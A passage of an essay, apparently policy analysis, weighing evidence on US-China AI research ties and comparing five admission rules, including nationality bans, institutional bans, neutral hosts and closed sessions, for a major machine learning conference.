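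China's home bias was already 28.5 per cent in 2000, long before the current tension. A conference ban would take away one of the remedies for this existing problem, because an American who would never search for a paper from Hefei may stop at its poster during a conference.

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of distance on co-authorship and citations. The effect on co-authorship grew between 2000 and 2022, despite video calls, while the effect on citations was close to zero. This supports the objection as far as reading goes, but also suggests that the internet has not replaced the meetings at which people decide to work together.

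#### AI research on its own

Most of this evidence covers science as a whole. For AI, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly two million papers to compare the links between countries with what chance would produce, given how much each country collaborates and cites. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but since 2000 the number has fallen increasingly below what the growth of both countries would predict. Citations between them showed the same pattern.

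This divergence began about 16 years before the political break, so politics can't be the only cause. The biggest producers of AI research have mostly been drifting apart, even within Europe. Perhaps a large research community needs foreigners less.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that international collaborations were a smaller share of machine learning papers in 2024 than in 2020, and links the fall to a decline in work between China and the United States. The pandemic also restricted travel during part of that period, for reasons unrelated to rivalry between the two countries. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that joint work between the two countries had more impact. But strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily, so collaboration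 need not be the only reason their papers do well.

### Who relies on whose research?

In the 1920s, the scientists who lost most were those who had relied on the other side's best work. For AI, the question is which country's researchers now rely on the other side's best work, as American biochemists did in 1914.

Measured by citations, China depends more on American research than the United States does on Chinese research. Chinese scientists cite American work many times more often than American scientists cite Chinese work. Aghion and colleagues calculate that about half of China's papers in top journals involve someone with a present or past American affiliation. About a third of America's top papers involve someone with a Chinese one. A ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese researchers more at first, as its supporters intend.

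By people, the United States depends heavily on China. The figure of 41 per cent comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They started with the 25,677 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025 and traced the careers of more than 10,000. Stan gives the main results:

| Share of top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
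|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Working in the United States | 46 per cent | 34 per cent |
| First degree from a Chinese university | 46 per cent | 57 per cent |

Over the same period, the share of researchers in America with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also describe a lasting American strength that depends on Chinese talent.

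The Carnegie count only includes people who publish at NeurIPS, so a researcher who leaves a university for a company that keeps its work secret disappears from it. Google was the top employer in 2022, and Peking and Tsinghua universities now hold the first two places, which could partly mean that Google's researchers are publishing less. Ma and Yang note that American laboratories keep releasing the leading models, with Chinese ones close behind. The figures probably exaggerate China's share of frontier work, but they are still the right ones for a conference, which can only exclude people who would otherwise come.

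China's AI papers have also received more citations on average than American ones since about 2019, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Many of those citations come from China, so the higher average doesn't show that foreigners now rely on Chinese work. But if Chinese researchers are producing more of the best published work and Americans seldom cite it, Americans could lose a lot from a ban without noticing.

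Older data for all fields show signs of this. *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 2010 to 2019. When it leaves out papers written jointly with China, China's partners lose a larger share of their output than China does.

Researchers who are sent home also take knowledge with them. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, studied the people behind DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its powerful open models. The 80 contributors who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most accomplished group, and most of them are now in China. Someone who wants to keep American methods from China could take this as a reason to admit fewer Chinese researchers or to encourage more of them to stay. Flynn and colleagues' results favour the second.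 After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those from the best universities were the most likely to go elsewhere. More of them enrolled in other English-speaking countries, so they still got the training, and America lost the chance to hire them.

### Choosing a rule for a conference

Suppose an American foundation runs a machine learning conference about the size of NeurIPS. Two fifths of its authors work in China, and it has accepted a paper on an AI agent that finds security flaws in software. Officials ask the organisers to make sure the conference does not help the Chinese army. The organisers consider five rules.

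| Rule | Knowledge flow | Safety norms | Retaliation | Security gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by nation | Large loss on both sides | Lost for all of China | Almost certain, perhaps lasting | Small, since papers stay online |
| Ban by listed institution | Small direct loss, wider caution | Lost for the listed companies | Likely if the list goes beyond the law | Some, against military laboratories |
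| Screening individuals | Moderate loss through fear | Weaker | Likely | Good in theory, poor in practice |
| Neutral host country | Gain | Gain | Unlikely | None |
| Open meeting with closed sessions | Small loss | Mostly kept | Unlikely if the test isn't nationality | Good for specific methods |

These predictions are judgements, since nobody has tried the five rules on comparable conferences. The evidence favours combining the last two by holding an open meeting in a country that will admit everybody, with a few closed sessions on dangerous methods.

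A ban by nation requires a definition of nation. If it means citizenship, the ban would also exclude many of the foundation's own American-based authors and reviewers. If it means place of work, the ban would remove two fifths of the programme. Either way the officials would gain little, because the paper on security flaws would still be online. Chinese engineers could no longer question its authors in person, but American engineers would also lose the chance to question the Chinese.

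The 1920s record weighs most heavily against a ban on everyone in China, which would shut out today's equivalents of Hilbert and Einstein and could provoke a counter-boycott that outlasts it. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott of NeurIPS over a much narrower clause, and a full ban would give them a far better argument for building a rival conference with its own checklists and benchmarks. It would also undercut Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao who argue for working with foreigners on safety, much as the interwar boycott undercut Einstein.

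A ban on listed institutions would match the officials' worry more closely than a ban on a whole country. In 1919, such a rule could have excluded Haber's institute in Berlin, which did the poison gas research, while admitting the Göttingen mathematicians. Critics could still have called it a double standard, as they could today if a conference banned Chinese military universities but admitted American universities with Pentagon contracts.

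The rule also excludes some of the people safety researchers would most like to influence, such as engineers at Huawei or SenseTime. It would also affect people who aren't on the list. Flynn and colleagues count only 77 cases brought under the China Initiative. Yet Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities, in which 16 per cent of the scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often because they wanted to keep their distance. An organiser can limit this effect by publishing the full list, stating that co-authors at other institutions are welcome and never adding names that the law doesn't require.

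**Screening individuals** is the fairest rule in principle, because it judges people by what they have done, but a conference with more than 20,000 authors would have to rely on volunteers to guess from names and online profiles who works for an army. The Paris academy could screen its members in 1915 because it knew them and anyone could read the signatures on the Manifesto. Conference volunteers would let in a spy with a clean record and reject an honest student with an awkward former employer. If they relied on Chinese names, they would add to the fear that already seems to have reduced the output of Chinese researchers in America.

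Screening also forces those who pass to decide whether to accept special treatment. Some approved Chinese researchers would probably refuse it, as Einstein did in 1924, out of loyalty or because their employers would ask why the Americans had approved them. Screening makes more sense for a workshop of 40 people, where the organisers can phone a referee.

Holding the conference in a neutral country doesn't address the officials' security worry, but it removes the visa problem and makes attending less political. Neutral countries helped a great deal in the 1920s. For example, Copenhagen issued comet circulars, and neutral countries campaigned against the ban inside the IRC.

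It's harder now to say which countries are neutral. Gallo and colleagues find that AI researchers in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have been growing closer to both the American and the Chinese research communities, though some of these countries are also close American allies. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China. Singapore, which hosted the 2025 meeting on safety research, has moved the other way. The data on papers end in 2021, and an organiser can't infer from research ties how a consulate will treat applicants.

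US sanctions bind an American foundation wherever it holds its conference. A foundation that wanted neutral rules would therefore have to register in a neutral country as well as meet there, and American agencies might then discourage their grant holders from attending.

**Closed sessions** deal with working attacks, the one thing in this example that could do direct harm. A public talk on the security flaws paper could cover the general method and the lessons for defenders, while a closed session could share working attacks only with the people who maintain the affected software. Chinese maintainers would attend if their software was affected. Researchers would lose little knowledge under this rule, because a working attack is useful to few of them. Aghion and colleagues' results also suggest that the larger losses come from broken working relationships, and this rule breaks few of them.

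Much depends on who decides on admission, and how. Private invitations could keep Chinese researchers out without any formal rule, as they kept Germans out of the 1924 Solvay Conference. Written admission criteria would prevent that, provided that a Chinese laboratory could meet them. The organisers might require attendees to sign a confidentiality agreement and to work for an employer that publishes its safety tests, which would also reward employers for publishing them.

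Closed sessions could also take the frankest discussion of what models can do out of the open ones. If Chinese experts can rarely attend the closed sessions, they will still get checklists and benchmarks from the conference. But the conference will be much less useful for agreeing on which dangers are real, because experts settle such questions by arguing over the details that the organisers withhold.
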